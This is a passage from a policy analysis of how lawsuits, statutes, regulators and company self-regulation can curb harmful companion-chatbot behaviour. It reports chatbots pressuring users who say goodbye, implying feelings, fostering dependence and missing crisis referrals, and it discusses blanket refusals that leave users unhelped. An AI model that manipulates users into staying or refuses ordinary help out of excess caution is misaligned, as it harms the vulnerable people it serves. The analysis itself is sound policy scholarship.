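While the block was in force, it stopped everything Replika did with users in Italy, including adults who enjoyed it. The lasting order was much narrower, requiring Luka to have a lawful reason for using people's data, explain that use properly and keep minors out more effectively.

In February 2023 Luka also removed erotic role-play from Replika worldwide, which distressed some users. It later restored the feature for longstanding customers. The Italian case may have influenced the removal, but the final decision doesn't list erotic role-play with adults as a failure.

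The case shows that a data protection regulator can act quickly when a company has neglected the basics. Doing the same against a larger company would be harder. Luka had no main office in the EU, so the Garante could handle the matter as a national case. A company with its European headquarters in Dublin would answer mainly to the Irish regulator, and regulators in other countries could impose only temporary emergency measures on their own.

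The decision also largely did not address Replika's emotional behavior. In the 2025 tests of farewells, Replika was one of the five apps that pressured users to stay. Even if the app had a sound legal basis, a clear privacy policy and a reliable age check, it could still plead with an adult not to leave. To stop that under the GDPR, the Garante would have to show that the pleading used the person's data unfairly, for example by drawing on what he had confided about his divorce.

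## Company policies and industry self-regulation

Luka could adopt a rule that stops Replika from pleading with users who want to leave, even without a new law or an order from the Garante. But it could drop that rule just as easily.

Self-regulation works only if a company publishes a standard that outsiders can check, such as "our chatbot will not pressure a user who says goodbye." Someone must test the chatbot against that standard, and someone independent of the company must confirm the results. A company that fails must lose something it values, such as money, a certification or its place in an app store. Chatbot companies have mostly written standards and run their own tests.

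### What the companies have promised

Character.AI made the most drastic change. On October 29, 2025, it announced that users under 18, about 10% of its 20 million users, would lose open-ended chat with its characters by November 25 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Until then, it limited minors to two hours of chat a day, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025). Australia's eSafety Commissioner describes the remaining service for teenagers as a separate experience with restricted chat features.

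Character.AI's age limit is clear, and anyone can test it by opening an account as a 15-year-old. But it does little to stop a 15-year-old who claims to be 20. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the planned age checks the day after the announcement.

OpenAI continued to let teenagers use ChatGPT and wrote rules for how it should treat them. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), the company said it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict. It introduced parental controls the same month. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can block ChatGPT at certain hours, turn off memory and receive an alert if the system detects that the teenager is in acute distress.

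In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes the principles as "intended model behavior," so they don't guarantee how the models will behave. The company tightened them for the August 2026 launch of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that it turns on for users aged 13 to 17. Under the new version, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). As written, these rules are close to some of New York's bans.

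OpenAI began using an age prediction model in January 2026 to find teenagers who don't give their real age. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals it uses, including the user's stated age, the age of the account, usage patterns and the times of day the user is active. If OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, it applies the teenage version of ChatGPT. Adults who get that version by mistake can verify their age by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity verification company.

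OpenAI also planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. An executive expected this "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026, according to LatestLY. By September, after repeated delays, the company had no launch date and still restricted erotic content for adults (Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026)).

Meta's written standards for its chatbots allowed them to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Reuters revealed this in August 2025, when it published parts of the internal document, which ran to more than 200 pages and had been approved by Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Parents could not have objected earlier because Meta had kept the standards secret.

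Later that month Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to avoid discussing suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with them. In January 2026 it announced it was suspending teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. By August, Ambrose was describing Meta's policy as barring teenagers from AI characters unless a parent approves.

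### How far outside pressure drove the changes

Many of these changes followed lawsuits, official inquiries or bad publicity.

| Date | Outside pressure | Company policy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies | Character.AI announces measures against sexual conversations with minors on the same day |
| August 2025 | Reuters publishes Meta's internal standards, and Raine's parents sue OpenAI | Meta removes the passages and restricts romantic conversations with teenagers |
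| September 2025 | The FTC questions seven companies about companion chatbots | OpenAI announces age prediction and introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | Two senators announce the GUARD Act on October 28 | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for minors on October 29 |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI's ban takes effect |
| December 2025 | – | OpenAI publishes its principles for users under 18 |
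| January 2026 | Garcia and other families settle with Character Technologies and Google | OpenAI starts using age prediction, and Meta suspends teenagers' access to AI characters |
| August 2026 | Meta settles with the states over social media | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI on October 14 | OpenAI announces new protections for teenagers on October 30 |

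The dates alone don't prove that pressure caused a change. The evidence is clearest for Meta, which removed the passages because a reporter asked about them. There is also direct evidence for Character.AI, which said it decided on the ban after evaluating news reports and feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents.

Futurism pointed out that Character.AI did not mention the lawsuits in that announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) nevertheless linked the ban to lawsuits as well as to lawmakers, and the law firm Morrison Foerster inferred from the timing that litigation was behind it. That inference is plausible, but Garcia had sued a full year earlier, which weakens it. The company had responded more quickly in October 2024, announcing new safeguards on the day she filed her suit, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to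 Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It can hardly have designed them in a day, so the suit may have affected the date of the announcement more than its content.

OpenAI probably had more than one motive for adding safeguards. It introduced parental controls about a month after Raine's parents sued and asked for them. It also needed a way to identify adults before it could offer them erotic content, and Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) connects the age prediction model to that plan. A company may therefore build a safeguard partly so that it can offer a riskier product.

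### Tests of ChatGPT for Teens

The most detailed independent test of these promises is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Between July and September 2026, testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after. They rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, the worst of five ratings.

| Safeguard | Test after the launch | Result |
|---|---|---|
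| Alerts to parents | Explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, for up to an hour | No alerts |
| Referral to help in a crisis | 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a referral | 26% of replies named no hotline, professional or medical resource |
| Age prediction | About 1,000 prompts over seven days on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, with some testers saying they were 13 | No account moved to the teenage version |
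| Break reminders | Nearly 2,000 prompts | Two reminders |
| Refusal of romantic and sexual role-play | All such requests in the test set | Refused every time |

The result on alerts is alarming, but some of the test accounts should not count as failures. OpenAI told the testers that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and some accounts were too new to produce one. Others had been linked for longer and still produced none. In separate testing over several weeks, a parent received two alerts after the launch, both within an hour of the relevant tests. The testers suspect that the system reacts more to a history of worrying conversations than to one severe disclosure. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could describe a suicide plan for the first time without a parent being alerted.

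Crisis referrals got worse on some measures after the launch. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and on depression prompts it fell from 63% to 3%. The share that offered any resource fell only from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six prompts that could easily be chance. The share that urged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The clinical reviewers also thought much of the advice was sound, such as when ChatGPT refused to give a 13-year-old a minimum calorie target and told her to see a pediatrician.

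The new version also asked fewer questions. Before the launch, nearly every reply to a crisis prompt contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint, but afterward 13% of replies did. OpenAI may have wanted to stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations, although some replies still invited users to keep chatting.

ChatGPT often broke OpenAI's rule against implying feelings. The testers gave it 168 prompts about subjects such as friendship and crushes, and most replies changed little after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it took the concern seriously but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It also answered "Are you cheating on me?" as a romantic partner, although it had refused every direct request for romantic role-play. The filter seems to detect requests for romance better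 than conversations that assume a relationship.

The parental controls had other gaps. If a parent blocked ChatGPT during certain hours, a teenager could get around the block by changing the device's time zone. Break reminders appeared only in single chats of more than 150 messages, and testers who spent three hours moving between chats saw none.

Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teenage version may not have caused the differences. It also didn't measure how often its graders agreed. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists new protections for teenagers from October 30, after the testing had ended, so OpenAI may since have fixed some of these problems. The tests still show that several safeguards were unreliable while OpenAI was advertising them. Robbie Torney, a colleague of the testers, said in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT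 for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) that a parent wouldn't be able to see how little had changed.

OpenAI's own tests give more favorable results. The company reported that ChatGPT's score on its emotional reliance test rose from 0.507 for an August 2025 model to 0.976 for the October version, where higher is better. Both sets of results could be accurate, because a reply that mentions a favorite color implies an inner life but may not encourage anyone to depend on ChatGPT. However, OpenAI chose the prompts and decided what counted as a pass, so an outside check is necessary. The company has since started publishing results for users under 18 when it releases new models.

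Other companies' chatbots have done badly in tests. In November 2025 Common Sense Media (2025) reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI consistently missed signs of common mental health conditions in teenagers. In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) found that Grok did not adequately identify users under 18 and often generated sexual and violent material.

### Ratings and industry programs

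Several schemes could provide the outside check that company policies lack. They differ considerably in what they test and in whether a company that fails faces any consequences.

| Scheme | Written standard | Test | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rules for teenagers | Public and detailed | OpenAI's own evaluations | None that OpenAI must accept | None within the scheme |
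| App store age ratings | Public age categories | Developer's questionnaire | Limited review by the store or a rating body | A new rating or removal from the store |
| Common Sense Media ratings | Eight published principles | Scripted conversations | Independent testers | Bad publicity |
| US advertising self-regulation | Advertising codes | Review of particular ads | Separate industry body | Publicity and referral to a regulator |
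| Safe harbor under COPPA | Rules at least as protective as the federal ones | Yearly review | Program that the FTC has approved | Discipline, expulsion and FTC enforcement |

Apple and Google have a powerful penalty available, because most companion apps would lose many of their customers if the two companies removed them from their app stores. But the stores base their age ratings mainly on developers' answers to a questionnaire. That works reasonably well for a film or a simple game, whose content is fixed, but a developer can't list everything a chatbot will say. Character.AI was rated 12 and up when Setzer downloaded it. To make the ratings useful for chatbots, the stores would have to test long conversations and repeat the tests after major updates.

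Common Sense Media tests conversations and is willing to give a famous product the worst rating. It shared a draft of the ChatGPT assessment with OpenAI for factual corrections but gave the company no say over the findings. Its only sanction is publicity, so OpenAI could ignore its call to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. The testers also have no access to OpenAI's internal data. At the launch, Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* asked how many families had linked accounts and how often alerts failed to go out, questions OpenAI could answer much better than any outsider.

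BBB National Programs, the nonprofit that runs the US advertising industry's self-regulation, wants to apply its experience to chatbots. Its National Advertising Division examines whether companies can support their claims and can refer companies to the FTC if they refuse to cooperate. That procedure would suit a claim such as "safe for teens." *AI Chatbot Companions*, by Protzmann, who leads the organization's AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative, argues that companies may need to adapt compliance methods from children's advertising and online safety. The article offers no standard or test for chatbots, so it is too early to judge the initiative.

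The most developed model is the safe harbor in COPPA, the US children's privacy law. An industry group writes privacy rules that protect children at least as well as the federal ones and asks the FTC to approve them. The group must review each member's practices at least once a year and discipline those that break the rules. A company that follows the approved rules counts as complying with the federal ones, which gives it a good reason to join.

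A legislature could, for example, limit how often a chatbot may respond manipulatively when a minor says goodbye, and let approved programs test for compliance. A company would get some protection from penalties as long as it passed. The programs could update their test phrases faster than a legislature could amend a statute.

Companies pay the self-regulatory programs that check them and can choose among several, so a strict program may lose members to a lenient one. In 2021 Aristotle International withdrew its COPPA program after FTC staff raised concerns that it wasn't monitoring members properly. A similar program for chatbots would need a regulator to repeat some of its tests and publish the failure rates. The program should protect members from penalties only for behavior it tested, so a company that passed a test on how its chatbot responds to goodbyes could still be penalized if the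 chatbot encouraged a suicide.

### Companies as authors of law

Companies also help write the laws that apply to them. After Newsom vetoed California's stricter chatbot bill in October 2025, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure to limit chatbots, and OpenAI proposed a competing one. In January 2026 they merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which included age assurance, parental controls, independent audits and a ban on encouraging emotional dependence in children. The legislature enacted limits instead, through SB 1119, which OpenAI supported.

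On a favorable reading, OpenAI contributed useful expertise, because a company that runs a chatbot for a billion people knows which safeguards are feasible and how often age checks fail. Its support may also have made the law easier to pass after the previous year's veto.

Legislators cut a general duty and punitive damages from SB 1119. Both would have increased OpenAI's legal exposure, and a suspicious reader might conclude that OpenAI helped choose rules it found acceptable while families were suing it. It isn't clear whether OpenAI asked for either cut.

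The evidence doesn't support the claim that OpenAI simply wrote its existing policies into law, because SB 1119 requires things the company wasn't already doing. From July 2027, long-term memory must be off by default for children in California, but it was on by default in the teenage accounts that Common Sense Media tested in September 2026. The law also sets default time limits, while OpenAI had relied on break reminders that rarely appeared. The law doesn't obviously burden small competitors more, because it gives them three extra years before their first audit. OpenAI may well have helped to keep out the terms it feared most, however.

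Common Sense Media is also in an awkward position because it negotiated a measure with OpenAI, whose products it rates. Its harsh assessment in October suggests that the deal did not make it lenient toward OpenAI. Still, an organization that negotiates with a company and rates its products should disclose those dealings alongside each rating.

Companies may also support a law that shifts some of their compliance work to others. *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era* (Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google and Meta backed California's AB 1043, which requires app stores and operating systems to tell apps a child's age, as declared by a parent. The law could spare families from proving a child's age to every app. It also suits Meta, which runs neither of the main app stores and would receive the age signal from Apple or Google. Legislators can use companies' advice more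 safely if they publish the wording each company proposes, so that opponents can see what that company would gain.

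## Choosing and combining the routes

A legislator or regulator who wants to stop a chatbot behavior can rely on lawsuits, write a rule, bring consumer protection cases, leave it to companies, or combine these. Economists have compared lawsuits and rules for decades, mostly for accidents and pollution. Their framework fits chatbots fairly well and helps explain why a combination that works on OpenAI may have no effect on a small foreign app.

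### Four factors

Economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) sets out the standard framework for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules. The framework has four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer may escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Lawsuits work best when the company knows the most, can pay and is likely to be sued. Otherwise, safety rules work better.

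A large chatbot company usually knows more about its product than any regulator. It can see how many 14-year-olds are online after midnight and measure what happens when it changes a character's instructions. This favors lawsuits, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to use what it knows to prevent it. But Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of liability discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing harm. A small developer that rents its language model may also know little more than the regulator does. A regulator that collected incident reports from every company could know more than any of them, but according to JCOTS, no such reporting system exists yet.

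*Liability versus Regulation for Controlling Product-Related Risks* (2012) finds that regulation generally works better when consumers judge risks fairly accurately, and liability when they don't. Liability can raise the price of a dangerous product, which discourages even buyers who don't see the danger. This effect is weaker for chatbots, since many are free.

Companies differ enormously in their ability to pay. Meta could agree to pay states about $12 billion over ten years, while a small developer with $2 million can't compensate one family for a $10 million loss. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that it has too little reason to be careful and too much reason to engage in risky activities. Unlike a fine, a rule can work even when the company has no money. Against a small or foreign app, a regulator therefore needs a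 sanction such as removal from app stores or a block like the one Italy imposed on Replika.

A company of any size may avoid being sued when the harm is small, spread over many people or hard to trace, and a foreign developer may have no assets a court can reach. Even in a strong case, jurors may not place all the blame on the company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the fault in invented cases involving generative AI, including one about a weight-loss plan. Thirty-six percent assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told participants that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Blame shifted to the victim or the AI's user in 27% to 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

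None of those cases involved a companion chatbot. The victim of a companion chatbot is usually its user, so if the blame shifted in the same way, it would fall on the injured person. In most states, a victim's share of the fault reduces the award, and in some states it can eliminate the award.

The fourth factor is administrative cost. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' time cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Those costs arise only after someone is harmed, but a rule costs money even when nobody is, because every company must test its product, keep records and perhaps check ages. Lawsuits are therefore the cheaper route for rare harms. For a common practice, such as a chatbot manipulating users who say goodbye, a few hundred test conversations would cost far less than thousands of lawsuits over lost sleep.

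### A feature that pays for itself

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) combines a company's ability to pay and its chance of escaping suit in one formula. If an accident causes harm *h*, the company has assets *y*, and the chance of a suit is *q*, the company expects to pay *q* times the smaller of *h* and *y*. It takes enough care only if a suit is certain and it can pay for all the harm.

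Suppose a companion app adds a feature that earns $10 million a year and causes $30 million of harm. Victims have a 20% chance of suing and winning. The company expects to pay 20% of $30 million, or $6 million, so it keeps the feature for an expected gain of $4 million. If the $10 million is the feature's only benefit, society is $20 million worse off.

Higher damages can change the company's decision. In his 2008 article, Shavell says courts should set damages by dividing the harm by the chance of liability. Here the award would be $150 million, five times the harm, so the company would expect to pay the full $30 million. A smaller increase would also be enough to make the company remove the feature. If a jury doubled the award with punitive damages, as the Los Angeles jury did in the social media case, the company would expect to pay $12 million.

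The table compares these policies with a $20 million fine that the company has a 60% chance of receiving, and with a ban. All the numbers are illustrative. The second column shows a company that can pay only $2 million, and the third shows a feature that looks manipulative but causes only $3 million of harm.

| Policy | $30 million of harm | $30 million of harm, company can pay $2 million | $3 million of harm |
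|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | Expects to pay $6 million, keeps the feature | Expects to pay $0.4 million, keeps it | Expects to pay $0.6 million, keeps it |
| Doubled damages | $12 million, removes it | $0.4 million, keeps it | $1.2 million, keeps it |
| Damages of five times the harm | $30 million, removes it | $0.4 million, keeps it | $3 million, keeps it |
| Fine of $20 million | $12 million, removes it | $1.2 million, keeps it | $12 million, removes it |
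| Ban that the company obeys | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it |

The third column shows the cost of a wrong ban. Removing the feature prevents $3 million of harm but gives up $10 million of benefit, a net loss of $7 million a year. The loss could be larger if the feature also gave users comfort they didn't pay for. The fine leads to the same mistake because it doesn't depend on the harm. Higher damages lead a solvent company to the right decision in both cases, if the jury measures the harm correctly.

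That is a large condition, and punitive damages have other limits. Plaintiffs generally have to prove something worse than carelessness, such as a conscious disregard for safety. The US Supreme Court has also suggested that punitive damages of more than four times the compensation may come close to the constitutional limit, and Shavell's award in this example would be exactly four times. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* recommends punitive damages where the harm would exceed what a company or its insurer could pay. Such damages would help only if courts awarded them in earlier, smaller cases, while the company still had money to lose.

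Fines and lawsuits can also work together when neither would be enough alone. If the company already expects to pay $6 million in damages, a 50% chance of a $9 million fine adds $4.5 million to its expected costs and makes the feature unprofitable.

Shavell's model gives a broader reason to combine regulation with liability. A regulator that can't measure each company's risk has to set one standard for all, which will be too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. If companies also face lawsuits, the riskiest have a reason to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set it lower. For chatbots, a statute could require basic tests and protective defaults, while the threat of damages pushes companies whose apps have many vulnerable users to do more. But lawsuits add nothing to the rule if companies can easily escape them or can't pay damages.

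### Three limits compared

The best route also depends on the behavior being limited. The next table compares the routes for sexual role-play with a minor, encouragement of suicide, and pressure on an adult to keep talking.

| Route | Who decides, and how soon | Sexual role-play with a minor | Encouragement of suicide | Pressure to keep an adult talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury lawsuit | A judge and jury, often years after the injury | Clear wrong, but damages set no precise limit. Leaves out children who tell nobody | Judges one conversation in detail. Leaves out families who can't prove the cause | Imprecise. Leaves out nearly everyone, because few have a provable injury |
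| Statute or design code | Legislators and regulators, before the injury but often after years of debate | Precise. Leaves out minors who pass as adults | Precise about suicide methods and crisis referrals, less so about tone. Leaves out users of apps that ignore the law | Precise if it caps a failure rate. American chatbot statutes mostly leave out adults |
| Consumer protection case | An attorney general or agency, then a court or a settlement, usually over months or years | Precise if the final order spells it out. Leaves out users of other companies' apps | Precise about false safety claims, less so about replies. Leaves out users of other companies' apps | Imprecise until an order defines it. Leaves out users of other companies' apps |
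| Company policy | The company, possibly within days | Precise if published. Leaves out minors who pass as adults | Can be detailed and easy to update. Leaves out everyone if the company drops it | Can be precise. Leaves out users of companies that profit from the pressure |

A statute should be the main legal route for stopping chatbots from engaging in sexual role-play with minors. Drafters can define the behavior, and most people agree that it should stop. A child may be too ashamed to tell anyone, or may not recognize the harm, so a company could easily avoid being sued. A ban also takes little of value away from minors. The main harm is to adults whom an age check mistakes for minors, so they need a quick way to appeal.

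Lawsuits are more useful against encouragement of suicide. The victim's family has a strong reason to sue and often has the chat log. Legislators would also struggle to specify in advance the right reply for every conversation. A statute can require the basics, such as refusing to explain methods, referring the user to help and testing each new model. The threat of liability gives the company a reason to deal with dangers that the statute doesn't mention.

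Ramakrishnan proposes making these lawsuits easier by having courts treat it as a malfunction when a chatbot causes a suicide by encouraging it. The family would still have to prove that the encouragement caused the death, but they could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the company was careless. Many states already do something similar for products that plainly malfunction. The change would matter because families may struggle to find independent experts. Many people who understand these models have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access.

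Injury suits are poorly suited to stopping chatbots from pressuring adults to keep talking. Few people will hire a lawyer over a lost minute or evening, so the chance of liability is close to zero. A strict ban would block role-play that some adults enjoy, such as a possessive vampire who begs them not to leave. A better rule would require an easy exit and a plain goodbye by default, and let adults turn the pleading back on. JCOTS recommends this kind of default, which protects users while respecting their preferences. A public enforcer can use a test account to check compliance, and a mistaken rule would do little harm because adults could change the default.

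To choose a route for another behavior, a drafter can ask the same questions. Would injured users sue, and could the company pay? Could two testers agree on whether the behavior had occurred? What would users lose if the rule were wrong? Flattery, for example, produces few lawsuits and is hard to define, and some users benefit from encouragement. It makes sense to first require companies to measure it and publish the results, and to consider a ban only if the results show a clear pattern of harm.

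### How a rule can help in a lawsuit

A plaintiff who alleges negligence normally has to convince the jury what a careful company would have done, but a statute can set that standard. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that if a company broke a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Lawyers call the conclusive version negligence per se.

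Suppose a company never sets up the suicide protocol that California requires, and its chatbot explains a method to a 16-year-old who then dies using it. His parents can point to the missing protocol instead of debating what a reasonable company would have built. They still have to show that a protocol would probably have prevented his death. If the company's only breach were publishing an audit summary late, that would help them very little.

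A family may be able to use a breach of a statute in court even if the statute doesn't let them sue. Only New York's attorney general can enforce the state's bans on companion features, for example, but a family could cite a breach in an ordinary negligence suit. A court might accept the breach as evidence, or it might decide that legislators meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general. The EU's new liability directive is more favorable to claimants, because it requires courts to presume a product is defective when it breaks a relevant safety rule.

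Many states require a plaintiff to prove that a safer design was feasible, and a design code can also help with that. If a company turns off notifications and long-term memory for teenagers to comply with a code in California, it can't plausibly tell a jury in another state that its product can't work that way. American evidence rules generally prevent a plaintiff from using a change made after the injury to prove fault, but the plaintiff may use it to prove feasibility if the company disputes that. A competitor's compliance is also useful evidence of feasibility.

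Requiring companies to test for manipulative replies and keep the results can reduce their incentive to avoid finding problems, because they can no longer protect themselves by remaining ignorant. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could let companies use such investigations as evidence that they were careful. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that injures someone after failing to investigate and disclose harm, or failing to hire independent auditors. The two ideas are compatible because both encourage companies to look for problems.

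### Whether compliance should be a defense

Companies that follow a chatbot statute will want protection from lawsuits in return. By default, American courts treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find the company negligent. Legislators could make compliance a full defense, which would defeat the claim, or a partial one, which might rule out punitive damages or make the plaintiff prove more.

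The best economic argument for a defense is that courts make mistakes. In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2013), some companies are safe and others need extra precautions, but a court may confuse the two after an accident. Fear of a mistaken verdict can keep safe companies out of a business that benefits the public. A regulator can reduce that fear by classifying products in advance and limiting liability for those it considers safe, even though it makes mistakes too.

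In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, complying with regulation should be a full defense if the activity does more good than harm even when companies neglect necessary precautions. Otherwise, a company that complies should pay reduced damages. They think a full defense might suit some very beneficial medicines but not cars or airplanes. American law doesn't follow this pattern exactly. The Supreme Court has held that federal approval blocks suits over medical devices but not over drugs.

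A general assistant that helps millions of students might meet the test for a full defense, but a romantic role-play app that admits 13-year-olds almost certainly wouldn't. The comparison with medical devices also favors caution, because a company can comply with California's chatbot law without a regulator examining and approving its product before release.

The main argument against a full defense is that it would give companies little reason to do more than the rule requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even a shield limited to compliant companies could freeze AI safety practices at an early stage. This is a serious problem for chatbots because a new model can behave in ways nobody anticipated when legislators wrote the rule. A full defense would also make lobbying more valuable, since a company that helped weaken the standard would gain protection from lawsuits as well as cheaper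 compliance.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whose views Weil (2025) disputes in *The Case for AI Liability*, thinks it is too early to rely on existing injury law because norms for AI are still developing. His concern is a fair warning about mistaken verdicts, but if nobody yet knows what good practice looks like, legislators also can't confidently write a standard that should fully protect companies that follow it from liability.

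Another difficulty is that a legal shield for developers is useful only if the standards they must meet are good. California's proposed SB 813 would have shielded AI developers that met third-party standards, even if those standards weren't written into law. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* expresses doubt that state governments have the expertise and capacity to oversee schemes like this.

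There is still a case for giving companies some credit for compliance. Logue's *Coordinating Sanctions in Tort* considers how injury law should adjust when an agency already regulates an activity. If a company had to pay for the full harm through both fines and damages, it would pay twice and might withdraw a useful product.

A partial defense seems the best compromise. It could protect a company from punitive damages over behavior that an independent tester recently checked, but leave it liable for compensation. The company should lose that protection if it hid a danger from the tester or ignored one it discovered later. Otherwise the feature in the worked example could pass its test, go on causing $30 million of harm and remain profitable.

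### What insurance can add

Insurance can turn the remote threat of a lawsuit into a yearly bill. If insurers can see how careful a company is, they can charge less to companies that test their apps' replies to users in crisis than to those that don't. Insurers had a similar effect on cybersecurity. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that their worries about cyber risk in the 2010s helped make precautions such as multi-factor authentication standard.

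Insurance works less well if the insurer can't judge how careful the company is, because full coverage would then weaken the company's reason to be careful. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are skeptical about relying on it for AI.

For now, many insurers are avoiding the risk. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to a news report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counts 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and finds no standard state-regulated product to replace the lost coverage. Large developers have gaps in coverage too. For example, Anthropic's insurance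 didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

CSIS argues that many American businesses are effectively prohibited from doing anything they can't insure. That may be true of a hospital or a bank, but a small companion app can launch without coverage because usually nobody asks for it. So insurance exclusions could leave injured users worse off without making the app safer.

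Legislators could require companion apps to carry insurance or hold minimum assets, and app stores could ask for proof. Legislators could also extend liability to a better-funded business that has some control over the app, such as the supplier of its language model. Shavell lists minimum assets and this kind of shared liability among the standard remedies for companies that can't pay. Either remedy would raise costs for honest startups, and compulsory insurance would fail if no insurer offered it. Removal from the app stores would remain the more dependable sanction.

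### Signs of a badly chosen mix

Paper compliance, in which a company completes every document but its chatbot fails as often as before, is the easiest problem to miss. Regulators can detect it by running the same test conversations before and after a rule takes effect. If the paperwork grows and the failure rate doesn't fall, the rule should set a maximum failure rate instead of requiring more documents.

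Blanket refusals suggest that companies fear saying the wrong thing more than they value helping. A chatbot that ended every conversation mentioning sadness would score very well on a test of harmful replies, but it could leave a lonely teenager with only a hotline number. Tests should therefore count an unhelpful refusal as a failure and check whether the user was offered a way to reach a person. A legal defense for companies that follow a sound crisis protocol could also make them less afraid to let the chatbot keep talking.

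A fall in use of the regulated apps may only mean that users have moved elsewhere. After Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat, smaller developers advertised to attract them. Regulators should track downloads of unregulated apps and ask teenagers what they use, as well as monitoring the companies they already supervise. If many users leave for worse products, regulators can put pressure on app stores and model suppliers, or narrow the limit so that the safer product is still worth using.

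If companies stop studying harm after the first large verdicts, or settle every case without changing the product, lawsuits are costing money without making chatbots safer. Mandatory incident reports would help with the first problem. A state could address the second by seeking a consent judgment that requires a redesign, because a family that needs money for medical bills can't be expected to hold out for one.
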